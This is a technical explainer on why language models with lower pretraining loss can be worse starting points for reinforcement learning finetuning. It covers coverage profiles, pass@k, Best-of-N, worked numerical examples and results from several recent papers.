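# Why low cross-entropy pretraining loss can be anti-correlated with RL finetuning performance

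## What does it mean for pretraining loss and RL results to be anti-correlated?

Developers usually train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL) finetuning, the model generates answers to a set of tasks, a program or a second model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add a shorter stage between the two, supervised finetuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on chosen examples such as worked solutions. Robotics researchers do much the same, first training a robot's control policy to copy recorded demonstrations and then improving it through trial and error.

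Researchers judge pretraining by a prediction loss, and a model with lower loss is often a better starting point for RL. However, several studies report cases where it is a worse one. These cases are commonly called "anti-correlated", but the term covers findings that differ in what researchers varied and what they measured.

### The loss that pretraining lowers

Take a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $H$ tokens. A language model $\pi$ gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the data. For a single token, and for a whole response, the quantities to average are

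$$\ell_h = -\log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}), \qquad -\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell_h .$$

Averaging $\ell_h$ over all tokens gives the per-token loss, which is what most training curves show. (Perplexity is its exponential.) Summing $\ell_h$ over the tokens in each response, then averaging over responses, gives the sequence-level loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that per-token loss is modest in current language models, while sequence-level loss generally grows with length. Suppose two models have per-token losses of 0.50 and 0.49 in natural logarithms. Over a 500-token response, the difference adds up to 5, so the second model typically gives the reference response $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much probability.

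Cross-entropy has a fixed relation to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probability under the data distribution $\pi_D$ and the probability under the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) + \text{entropy of } \pi_D .$$

The entropy term measures how inherently unpredictable the data are and doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Practitioners report cross-entropy because they can estimate it from samples, whereas the KL divergence depends on the unknown $\pi_D$.

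Suppose the data answer some question with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. A model that matches these shares has a loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of the data. A model that puts 95% on A has a loss of 0.93, and the extra 0.32 is its KL divergence from the data. The second model's loss is higher because it is overconfident, meaning it puts more probability on A than the data justify. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that, in general, cross-entropy training favours well-calibrated probabilities, provided the training data represent the task. This makes the anti-correlation claim puzzling at first sight, because the usual explanation for it is that low-loss models are overconfident.

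The same loss can train a policy, which is a rule that gives probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy on a demonstrator's recorded states $s$ and actions $a$ by minimising $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$. *CADET* (2026), for example, describes a system for routing the wires on circuit boards that is trained first with BC on recorded routing decisions and then with RL.

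Many robot policies have no such log probability to report. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, and a popular way to generate it is diffusion: start from random noise and remove the noise step by step. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, give the usual training loss. Training mixes a demonstrated sequence of actions $a_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to make $a_t = \alpha_t a_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $t$ sets the noise level, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to recover the noise from the mixture and the robot's observation $o$:

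$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a_t, o, t)\|^2\,\right].$$

Denoising loss is a squared error, and its values are not comparable with cross-entropy. It is also often a poor predictor of a robot's success, so Sun and colleagues evaluate their policies offline by the squared distance between generated and demonstrated actions. "Lower loss" in a robotics paper can mean any of these measures.

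### What RL does with a pretrained policy

RL finetuning maximises the expected reward of the policy's own output, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. The basic method follows the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where the advantage $A$ is the amount by which a response beats what the policy achieves on average. Pretraining also moves along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The difference is that pretraining takes $y$ from the data and gives every example the same weight, while RL takes $y$ from the model and weights it by how well it did. If the policy never produces a good response during training, that response contributes nothing to the update, however good it is.

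GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL method for language models, computes the advantage from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise. If two responses in a group of eight get a reward of 1, each has an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other six has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt provides no learning signal.

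Two other procedures are common in this literature, and neither changes the model's weights. Best-of-N draws $N$ samples and keeps the one that a reward or verifier scores highest. Suppose a model gives a poor answer (reward 0.2) 60% of the time, a fair one (0.5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (1.0) 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.37 for a single sample. With four samples, the chance that at least one is excellent rises to 34%, and the average reward for the best of the four is 0.63. In a version used in robotics, a learned value function scores several candidate actions at each step and the robot executes the top one.

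Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per try, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, and benchmarks average this over problems. Because of this averaging, a model with higher pass@1 can have lower pass@k at larger $k$. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two hypothetical models and two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% for every $k$. The other solves each problem with probability 10% per try, so it scores 10% at $k=1$, passes the first model at $k=7$ and reaches 65% at $k=10$. For robots, Sun and colleagues define pass@k by running a simulated robot $k$ times from the same starting condition.

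When the reward is simply right or wrong and the verifier makes no mistakes, Best-of-N's success rate equals pass@N. Researchers often use these measures to estimate RL performance with less compute, since both RL and the measures depend on whether good responses turn up among the samples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives this practice some support. It ran RL directly on pretraining checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) and found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Estimating RL performance this way is still an inference, though, and a result about repeated sampling may not hold for RL.

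### The claim and its sources

The best-known wording of the claim comes from a robotics paper, *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025). Its review of related work summarizes five studies of language models as showing that cross-entropy does not predict performance after finetuning, and that "low cross entropy loss can be anti-correlated with finetuning performance" because the model can become overconfident. Anti-correlation is a much stronger claim than a lack of predictive power, and the paper says only that it can occur. The claim is also about finetuning in general, which includes RL.

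The five studies measured quite different things:

- Two of them scored models after supervised finetuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, used benchmarks after training on instructions or images, and left RL to future work. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, used reasoning and question-answering scores.
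- Two counted successes under repeated sampling: Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured pass@N on mathematics problems during SFT, and Chen, Huang and colleagues measured Best-of-N on an artificial graph-reasoning task.
- Only Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, ran RL. They started it from successive SFT checkpoints and measured accuracy on "out-of-distribution" tasks, whose rules differ from those in training.

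So none of the five studies compared pretraining loss with scores after RL. *The Coverage Principle*, which appeared two months before the robotics paper, uses the word "anti-correlated" to describe cross-entropy and Best-of-N performance. Later versions of the claim cover a broader outcome than Best-of-N. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that all five studies deal only with discrete next-token prediction, while their own paper is about continuous robot control.

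"Anti-correlated" here means that models with lower pretraining loss tend to score worse after RL. Because lower loss is better, this is statistically a positive correlation between loss and score. Shen and colleagues found the opposite in chess. They report rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.99 for pretraining loss and scores after RL, which means that models with lower loss tended to score higher.

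### Checkpoints, recipes and sizes

A correlation needs a set of models to run across, and the studies choose three kinds of set.

One way to compare models is to use a series of checkpoints from a single pretraining run, as Springer and colleagues did when they finetuned public checkpoints. Pretraining loss nearly always falls during a run, so anything that gets worse late in training will correlate with lower loss, even if the loss has nothing to do with it. The checkpoints can also differ in learning rate (the size of each update), which changes over a run. Springer and colleagues removed the learning-rate confound by training smaller models from scratch and lowering the learning rate to zero in each.

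Another comparison holds model size fixed and varies the data, the training objective or the way text is filtered. Zeng and colleagues made fifty variants of a one-billion-parameter model and used perplexity to predict which of each pair would perform better after SFT. The predictions were less accurate than chance. This may be partly because the variants had different training objectives. Some learned to fill in masked stretches of text, and left-to-right perplexity is not a neutral test of those models.

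Comparisons across model sizes tend to show the opposite pattern. Larger models usually reach lower loss and also perform better after finetuning, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

These results can all hold at once. For example, a small model's loss might fall from 2.9 to 2.8 late in training while its score after RL drops from 30 to 27, and a large model's loss might fall from 2.5 to 2.4 while its score drops from 50 to 47. Within each run, lower loss goes with a lower score, but across all four points, lower loss tends to go with a higher score. In this example, someone choosing which checkpoint of a run to finetune with RL would be right to prefer the one with higher loss, while someone choosing a model size would be right to prefer the one with lower loss.

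### Which loss, and which result

Training loss is measured on the examples the model learned from, and held-out loss on examples kept aside. When training loss falls while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting, and it would be unsurprising if it were then a poor starting point for RL. Sun and colleagues found something close to this in robot policies. Later checkpoints had lower training loss than earlier ones at every noise level, but higher held-out loss at low noise levels. The stronger claim requires held-out loss to fall as well. Jin and colleagues report such a case during SFT. Training loss and test loss on the familiar task both kept falling while out-of-distribution accuracy dropped, so they decline to call it overfitting.

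Training loss and held-out loss can diverge more when the model sees the same data repeatedly. Large-scale language pretraining typically makes about one pass over its text, so most examples are new to the model and the two losses stay close. SFT and robot pretraining often reuse much smaller datasets. Chen, Raventós and colleagues made four passes over 12,000 mathematics problems, and Sun and colleagues trained each single-task policy on 200 demonstrations. Evidence from those settings may not apply to a single pass through trillions of tokens.

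An RL result can mean either performance after RL or improvement during RL, and the two can rank models differently. If one model goes from 40% to 60% and another from 55% to 65%, the second performs better after RL, but the first improves more. In mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that their four-billion-parameter model scored higher than their one-billion-parameter model both before and after RL, yet did not gain more from RL. The larger model was therefore the better starting point when judged by final performance, but not when judged by improvement.

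The amount of RL matters too. Shen and colleagues describe the score after an amount $C$ of RL computation by a straight line in its logarithm,

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference budget $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. In their chess models, pretraining loss predicts the level $R_{\text{ref}}$, while the slope $B$ depends mainly on how many tokens the model saw in pretraining. The line holds only while scores are well short of their ceiling: on easy puzzles the stronger models have little left to gain, and their slopes shrink for that reason alone. Two models with different slopes can also change places as the budget grows, so a ranking of starting points holds only for the RL budget at which someone measured it.

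## How can a model with lower loss be less likely to find a right answer?

Cross-entropy loss is an average over the data, but RL and repeated sampling depend on whether a good response turns up in a limited number of tries. A model can lower its average loss by becoming more certain about prompts it already handles well, even if the right answers to other prompts almost disappear from its samples. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al.) gives a theory of when this can happen. Its main theorem, however, shows that under certain assumptions, minimising cross-entropy produces a model that gives good responses enough probability to turn up in a limited number of tries.

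### Two models and two kinds of prompt

Suppose that 90% of prompts are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind. Each prompt has exactly one right answer, and the data always give it. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on common prompts and 0.05 on rare ones. Model B gives it 0.9 and 0.0005. Their losses per response, in natural logarithms, are

$$\text{A: } -0.9\ln 0.5 - 0.1\ln 0.05 = 0.923, \qquad \text{B: } -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.0005 = 0.855 .$$

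B has the lower loss. Going from A to B lowers the loss by $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ on each common prompt and raises it by $\ln(0.05/0.0005) = 4.61$ on each rare one. Common prompts are nine times as frequent, so the total decrease is slightly larger than the total increase.

Averaging pass@k over the two kinds of prompt gives the following results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, common prompts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
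| Probability of the right answer, rare prompts | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.923 | 0.855 |
| pass@1 | 0.455 | 0.810 |
| pass@8 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| pass@64 | 0.996 | 0.903 |

B is much better with a single sample, but A overtakes it at six. With 64 samples, both models solve nearly every common prompt, but A solves 96% of the rare prompts compared with 3% for B. B would need about 6,600 samples per prompt to match A's results with 64.

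The logarithm in the loss causes the reversal. If a model gives the right answer probability $p$, the loss on that prompt is $\log(1/p)$, but finding the answer takes $1/p$ samples on average. Cutting $p$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds 4.6 to the loss and multiplies the average number of samples by 100. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measures a model's coverage by the average of $1/p$ over prompts, which is 3.8 for A and 201 for B.

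The example depends on fairly particular numbers. If rare prompts made up 12% of the data instead of 10%, A would have the lower loss. A would also have the lower loss if B's probability on rare prompts fell below about 0.00025, so the loss does limit how small that probability can get. A model that combined B's 0.9 on common prompts with A's 0.05 on rare ones would have a loss of 0.394 and would match or beat both models at every $k$. Lower loss goes with worse pass@64 here only because each model is better than the other on one kind of prompt and worse on the other kind.

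### The coverage profile

To describe this kind of failure in general, Chen and colleagues compare the probability that the model gives each response with the probability that the data distribution gives it. For a number $N \geq 1$, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right],$$

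where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. In words, it is the share of data responses to which the model gives at least $N$ times less probability than the data distribution does. Despite the name, a smaller value means better coverage.

In the example, the right answer has probability 1 under the data, so the ratio is $1/p$. For A it is 2 on common prompts and 20 on rare ones, and for B it is 1.1 and 2,000. At $N=2$, A's profile is 1 and B's is 0.1, so B has better coverage. At $N=10$, both are 0.1. At $N=64$, A's profile is 0 and B's is still 0.1, so A has better coverage. The ranking depends on $N$, just as the pass@k ranking depends on $k$.

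The profile and the KL divergence describe the same quantity, the log ratio $X = \log\left[\pi_D(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)\right]$ for a response drawn from the data. The KL divergence is its mean, and the coverage profile is its upper tail:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[X], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{\pi_D}[X \geq \log N].$$

Two distributions can have the same mean but very different tails. A model that assigned probability 0.425 to the right answer on every prompt would have the same loss as B, but its ratio would never exceed 2.4, so its profile would be zero for all $N \ge 3$.

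Nobody can compute the profile directly outside artificial tasks, because it depends on the unknown $\pi_D$. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi et al., 2026) therefore uses pass@k at large $k$ as a stand-in when answers are either right or wrong.

### Why Best-of-N depends on the tail

Suppose a response has probability $q$ in the data and $q/R$ under the model. Seeing it takes $1/q$ samples on average from the data distribution and $R/q$ from the model, so the model slows the search by a factor of $R$. A budget of $N$ samples can make up for an $R$ of roughly $N$, but not for one far above $N$.

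Chen and colleagues prove this in both directions. Take a task that rewards exactly those responses whose ratio is at least $2N$. The data distribution produces one of them with probability $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The model gives them at least $2N$ times less, so $N$ samples from the model include one with probability at most

$$N \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}}{2N} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}.$$

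Best-of-N then scores at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ below a single draw from the data distribution. Conversely, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $N \geq 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, Best-of-N scores at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below that single draw on any task. This guarantee is conservative. For model A, $\mathrm{Cov}_{21}$ is zero, so about 126 samples guarantee a 95% success rate, but 64 samples give 99.6%.

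A good profile is enough for success on every task, but a bad one only means that at least one task will go badly. The profile also measures whole responses, including the reasoning that leads to an answer. A model might give almost no probability to the particular derivations in the data and still easily reach the right answers through other reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and define an answer-level profile, which is never larger than the full one and can be much smaller.

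The tail also matters in a result about benchmarks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$, averaged over many problems, often falls as a power of $k$. On a single problem with success rate $p$, the chance of failing all $k$ tries is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially in $k$. When $k$ is large, nearly all the remaining failures therefore come from problems where $p$ is around $1/k$ or less, and how well the model does on problems it usually solves barely affects the average. The paper proves that the average follows a power law $k^{-b}$ if and only if the density of problems with success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero.

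### What a low KL divergence guarantees

Since the mean and the tail belong to the same distribution, a small mean does put some limit on the tail. For $N > e$, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) \leq \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi)}{\log(N/e)} .$$

The proof uses the ratio $r = \pi_D/\pi$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log r$ over the data. The average of $1/r$ over the data is at most 1, because it is a sum of the model's own probabilities. The KL divergence is therefore at least the average of $\log r - 1 + 1/r$. This expression is never negative, and it increases with $r$ when $r$ is above 1. A share $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ of the responses has $r \geq N$, and for these the expression is at least $\log N - 1 = \log(N/e)$. The KL divergence is therefore at least $\mathrm{Cov}_N \log(N/e)$, and dividing by $\log(N/e)$ gives the bound.

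The data have no entropy, so each model's KL divergence equals its loss. The resulting upper bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_{64}$ is 0.29 for model A and 0.27 for model B, while the true values are 0 and 0.1. Both bounds hold, but they rank the models in the wrong order.

The larger problem is length. To bring the bound down to a level $\varepsilon$, one needs

$$N \approx \exp\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

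up to a constant factor, and the KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose each token contributes 0.01. A 50-token response then has a KL divergence of 0.5, and the bound guarantees that 90% of responses are covered at $N \approx 400$. A 500-token response has a KL divergence of 5, and the same guarantee requires $N \approx 10^{22}$. By this reckoning, repeated sampling from a language model should hardly ever work on long answers.

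No proof using only the KL divergence could make the bound much tighter. For example, if the data give a certain response probability 0.1 and the model gives it 1/64 of that, the true $\mathrm{Cov}_{64}$ is 0.1 and the bound gives 0.102. The KL divergence can also grow with response length. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of sequence models to show this. For any learner that picks a model from the family after seeing $n$ examples, some data distribution in the family gives a KL divergence of at least $H/(4n)$ for responses of $H$ tokens, with probability at least 1/4.

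A large KL divergence can come from a small number of responses, which the bound does not take into account. In the simplest case, there are no prompts and only two possible responses, 0 and 1. The response 1 has a small probability $p^\star$ under the data distribution, and the learner estimates $p^\star$ by the frequency of 1 among $n$ examples. With $p^\star = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, there is a 37% chance that the examples contain no 1. The learner then gives 1 a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the learner misses only 1% of the data distribution, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.01 for every $N \geq 2$.

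For any $p^\star$, the coverage profile is of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. If $n$ is well above $1/p^\star$, the estimate is very likely at least half the true value, so no response is underweighted by more than a factor of 2. If $n$ is smaller, the learner may miss the response, but the response is then rare enough that missing it adds at most about $1/n$ to the profile. Missing a response can increase the KL divergence without limit, but it increases the coverage profile by at most the response's probability under the data distribution.

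This can make the profile less sensitive to rare responses than a developer would want. If the model never produces a kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the data, the profile changes by only 0.001, even if a later task requires exactly that kind of response.

### The graph-search experiment

Chen and colleagues use an artificial task to show that coverage can get worse while KL divergence improves. The model receives a list of the connections in a graph, a start node and a goal node, and must write out a path from start to goal. Each path passes through eight layers of four nodes each, one layer at a time. In six layers, only one node leads onward. In the other two, which vary from graph to graph, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered node lead onward. Each graph therefore has four valid paths, but the data contain only one.

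The graph's class determines which path appears in the data. In 90% of graphs, the path goes through the node in each layer whose number has the same parity as the layer's number. In the other 10%, it goes through the other node. A model could in principle infer the class from the parity of the sum of a particular half of the node numbers in the prompt. This is too difficult for the model to learn during the experiment, so it effectively has to guess the class.

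The model was a small, six-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Its pretraining data mixed three classes equally: the two above, and a third in which the data follow any of the four valid paths at random. After 200,000 pretraining steps, the researchers finetuned the model for 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture. Their measurements come from this finetuning. Every batch contained new examples, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the outcome.

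KL divergence fell throughout finetuning, but the coverage profile improved only until partway through, then worsened as the model assigned less probability to the rarer class.

In a simplified example, a model has learned everything about the task except how to tell the classes apart, so it divides its probability between two candidate paths. An even split has a KL divergence of 0.693. A 90/10 split that matches the class frequencies has 0.325, the lowest value possible for a model that can't recognise the class. Moving from the even split to the 90/10 split also raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.82. But pass@4 barely changes, from 0.938 to 0.934, and pass@12 falls from nearly 1 to 0.972. It falls because the 90/10 split underweights the rarer class's path by a factor of 10, while the even split underweights each path by at most a factor of 2.

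The measured results follow the same pattern. For pass@4, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted a checkpoint's score about equally well. For pass@8 and pass@12, the coverage profile predicted the score better, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one. The differences were small, though, since the pass@12 scores that Chen and colleagues plot lie between roughly 0.96 and 1.

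The 90/10 model in this calculation matches the frequencies in the data as closely as it can, so its coverage gets worse without any overconfidence. But it still gives the rarer path a probability of 0.1, so drawing more samples recovers that path, and pass@64 is above 0.999. Model B in the earlier example gave its rare answers a probability of 0.0005 when the rare prompts made up 10% of the data. Matching frequencies cannot produce a probability that low, so a loss of coverage on that scale needs a further cause.

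In a later experiment, Malladi and colleagues found a similar conflict between training methods instead of between checkpoints. In their version, each graph has eight valid paths. Pretraining teaches the model to choose among them evenly, and SFT then teaches it a rule that selects one. Ordinary SFT reached the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1. Three variants that stop training on examples the model already fits well all had higher cross-entropy, lower pass@1 and substantially higher pass@8.

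### Why minimising cross-entropy usually gives good coverage

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* concerns the model $\hat\pi$ that has the lowest training loss of any in a class $\Pi$, after training on $n$ examples. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimator. For $N \geq 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi,\, c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

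where $c$ is a constant and $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The covering number $\mathcal{N}(\Pi,\varepsilon)$ measures how rich the class is. It is the number of models one needs in order to have, for every model in $\Pi$, one whose log probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of it on every response.

The term multiplied by $1/\log N$ is close to the usual error rate for fitting a probability distribution, except that it shrinks as the sampling budget grows. The other term is the error from responses that were missing from the training data because there were too few examples, as in the example with 0 and 1. It measures the model class only at a coarse scale, where models count as different if their probabilities differ by a factor that is a power of $N$.

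The corresponding guarantee for KL divergence multiplies the usual error rate by $\log W_{\max}$, where $W_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which any model in the class underweights a response. This logarithm can be proportional to the number of tokens. The guarantee for coverage has no such factor. Chen and colleagues therefore say that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, meaning that a model can have good coverage on new data after far fewer examples than it would need for a low KL divergence.

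The proof relies on how the logarithm penalizes badly covered responses. If a model underweights a training response by a factor of $N$ or more, its log likelihood on that example is at least $\log N$ below the true distribution's. If this happens on a share $s$ of the $n$ examples, the total deficit on them is at least $s\,n\log N$. The model could offset this only by assigning higher likelihood than the true distribution to the other examples, and it is unlikely to gain much that way. If the model class contains the true distribution, the model with the lowest training loss must fit the training data at least as well as the true distribution does, so $s$ must be small. This bound on $s$ holds however large the deficit is on any one example.

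A second graph-search experiment shows the difference between the two measures. Chen and colleagues trained on paths with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path is valid. In 5%, half of the layers offer a choice of two nodes, and the choice in the data follows a rule too hard for the model to learn. (In the remaining 1%, the path in the data is chosen at random from 16 valid ones.) At the end of training, KL divergence had grown in proportion to path length, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ was about the same for all three lengths. A model that splits its probability evenly among the possible paths in the hard graphs underweights the data's path by a factor of 16, 256 or 4,096, depending on the length. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of this factor, while the coverage profile at $N=16$ includes the same 5% of graphs as uncovered at every length.

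The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the data distribution belongs to the model class. This assumption effectively fails in the first graph-search experiment because the model cannot learn to tell the two classes apart. Further training on the 90/10 mixture therefore could not bring the KL divergence to zero, and the model with the lowest loss has reduced coverage of the rarer class. If the model could identify the class, it could give the correct path a high probability on every graph, and low loss would no longer conflict with coverage. Similarly, a model that combined the strengths of models A and B would beat both.

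Chen and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail in this way when realisability doesn't hold. Their construction has two candidate models. The first is slightly wrong on common prompts and exactly right on rare ones, and it covers every response. The second is exactly right on common prompts but severely underweights one of the answers on rare ones. Maximum likelihood picks the second model, which has poor coverage, at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset.

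The theorem and the experiment are also compatible because the theorem bounds coverage only for a model that minimises the loss completely. It doesn't guarantee that the lower-loss model of two checkpoints, or of two imperfect models, has better coverage. Ordinary training also differs from complete minimisation. For a simplified class of language models, the researchers show that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can leave coverage poor for a number of steps that grows with response length, though a version that normalises the gradients avoids this.

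The theorem also only promises coverage of what the data contain. If good answers to a task are missing from the data, a perfect copy of the data distribution will not produce them. If they are present but rare, the guarantee weakens in proportion. When the data distribution answers correctly 10% of the time, a profile of $\varepsilon$ at $N/10$ guarantees a success rate within about $10\varepsilon$ of perfect with a budget of order $N$. At 0.1%, the multiplier is 1,000. (In robot learning, the corresponding requirement is that a policy should keep some probability on the actions its demonstrator might take.)

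### From repeated sampling to RL

All of these guarantees concern Best-of-N, which samples repeatedly from a fixed model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current RL methods can fail without coverage, but say the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unclear.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the starting probability of a right answer affects RL in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used RL to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only outputs that contained the exact string. Before RL, they finetuned some copies to make the quotation more likely and others to make it almost impossible. The first group learned quickly, and the second never learned. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% and succeeded after 40 steps without progress, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B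 started at about 0.5% and failed. Those two models differ in more than their starting probability, so the finetuned copies are stronger evidence.

The failure depends on the reward being all or nothing. Clay and colleagues also tried a reward based on how few edits were needed to turn the output into the quotation. With this partial credit, RL can teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, because each small improvement raises the reward and makes the next one easier to find. RL therefore doesn't always need the starting model to cover complete right answers.

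It is also not always sufficient. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, on which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response. They apply REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds, with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. The expected reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls to a value that is exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is how close to the maximum reward the policy has to get. Recovering from this takes exponentially many steps.

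This can happen because, in their setting, the policy gradient changes each response's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain faster than a less common but better one, the best response, and take probability away from it. Penalizing movement away from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow the best policy is too weak to protect the best response during training. Regularly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy does help. Huang and colleagues prove that, for several methods with such resets, the starting model's coverage controls how many samples and steps are needed.

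## Where does overconfidence come from, and how does it hold RL back?

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily and is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so it is not an obvious cause of overconfidence. Training with it can even reduce overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on seven benchmark tasks cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B, which had already been through RL, while more GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

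However, the lowest loss guarantees calibration only if the model can represent the data distribution, has enough data to learn it and is trained to convergence. Real training fails to meet these conditions in several ways, not all of which show up in held-out loss.

### Four causes, and what held-out loss reveals

The simplest cause of overconfidence is repeated training on a small dataset. On the first pass every example is new, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. By the third or fourth pass, the model can lower its training loss by memorising the recorded answers. If each prompt appears with a single answer, training loss reaches zero when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, however uncertain the problem is. The model may then be just as certain about new prompts, where it is often wrong. This overconfidence usually shows up in held-out loss, which rises when the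 model is confidently wrong, but not in accuracy, because an overconfident model can choose the same answers as a calibrated one.

Limited capacity can also force a model to give up probability on hard prompts to do better on easy ones. This conflict requires at least two problems and a model that cannot improve on both, since Chen, Raventós and colleagues note that raising pass@1 on a single problem always raises pass@N on it too. Model B in the earlier two-model example, which gains on common prompts and loses on rare ones, could arise this way. Average held-out loss doesn't reveal B's weakness on rare prompts, because B has a lower average than A on new data as well. Measuring loss on rare prompts alone does reveal it, with 3.0 for A and 7.6 for B.

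Even when a model has spare capacity, easy examples can dominate the average loss that training minimises. Language models use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy pushes up the right answer's score with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Weighted by frequency, this push is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for model A's common prompts and $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$ for its rare ones. If both kinds of prompt depend on the same parameters, the updates mostly improve answers to the common prompts and may make the right answers to rare prompts less likely. This can be temporary, since the push from common prompts shrinks as their $p$ approaches 1. Average held-out loss can keep falling throughout, because it gives easy prompts the same weight as training does.

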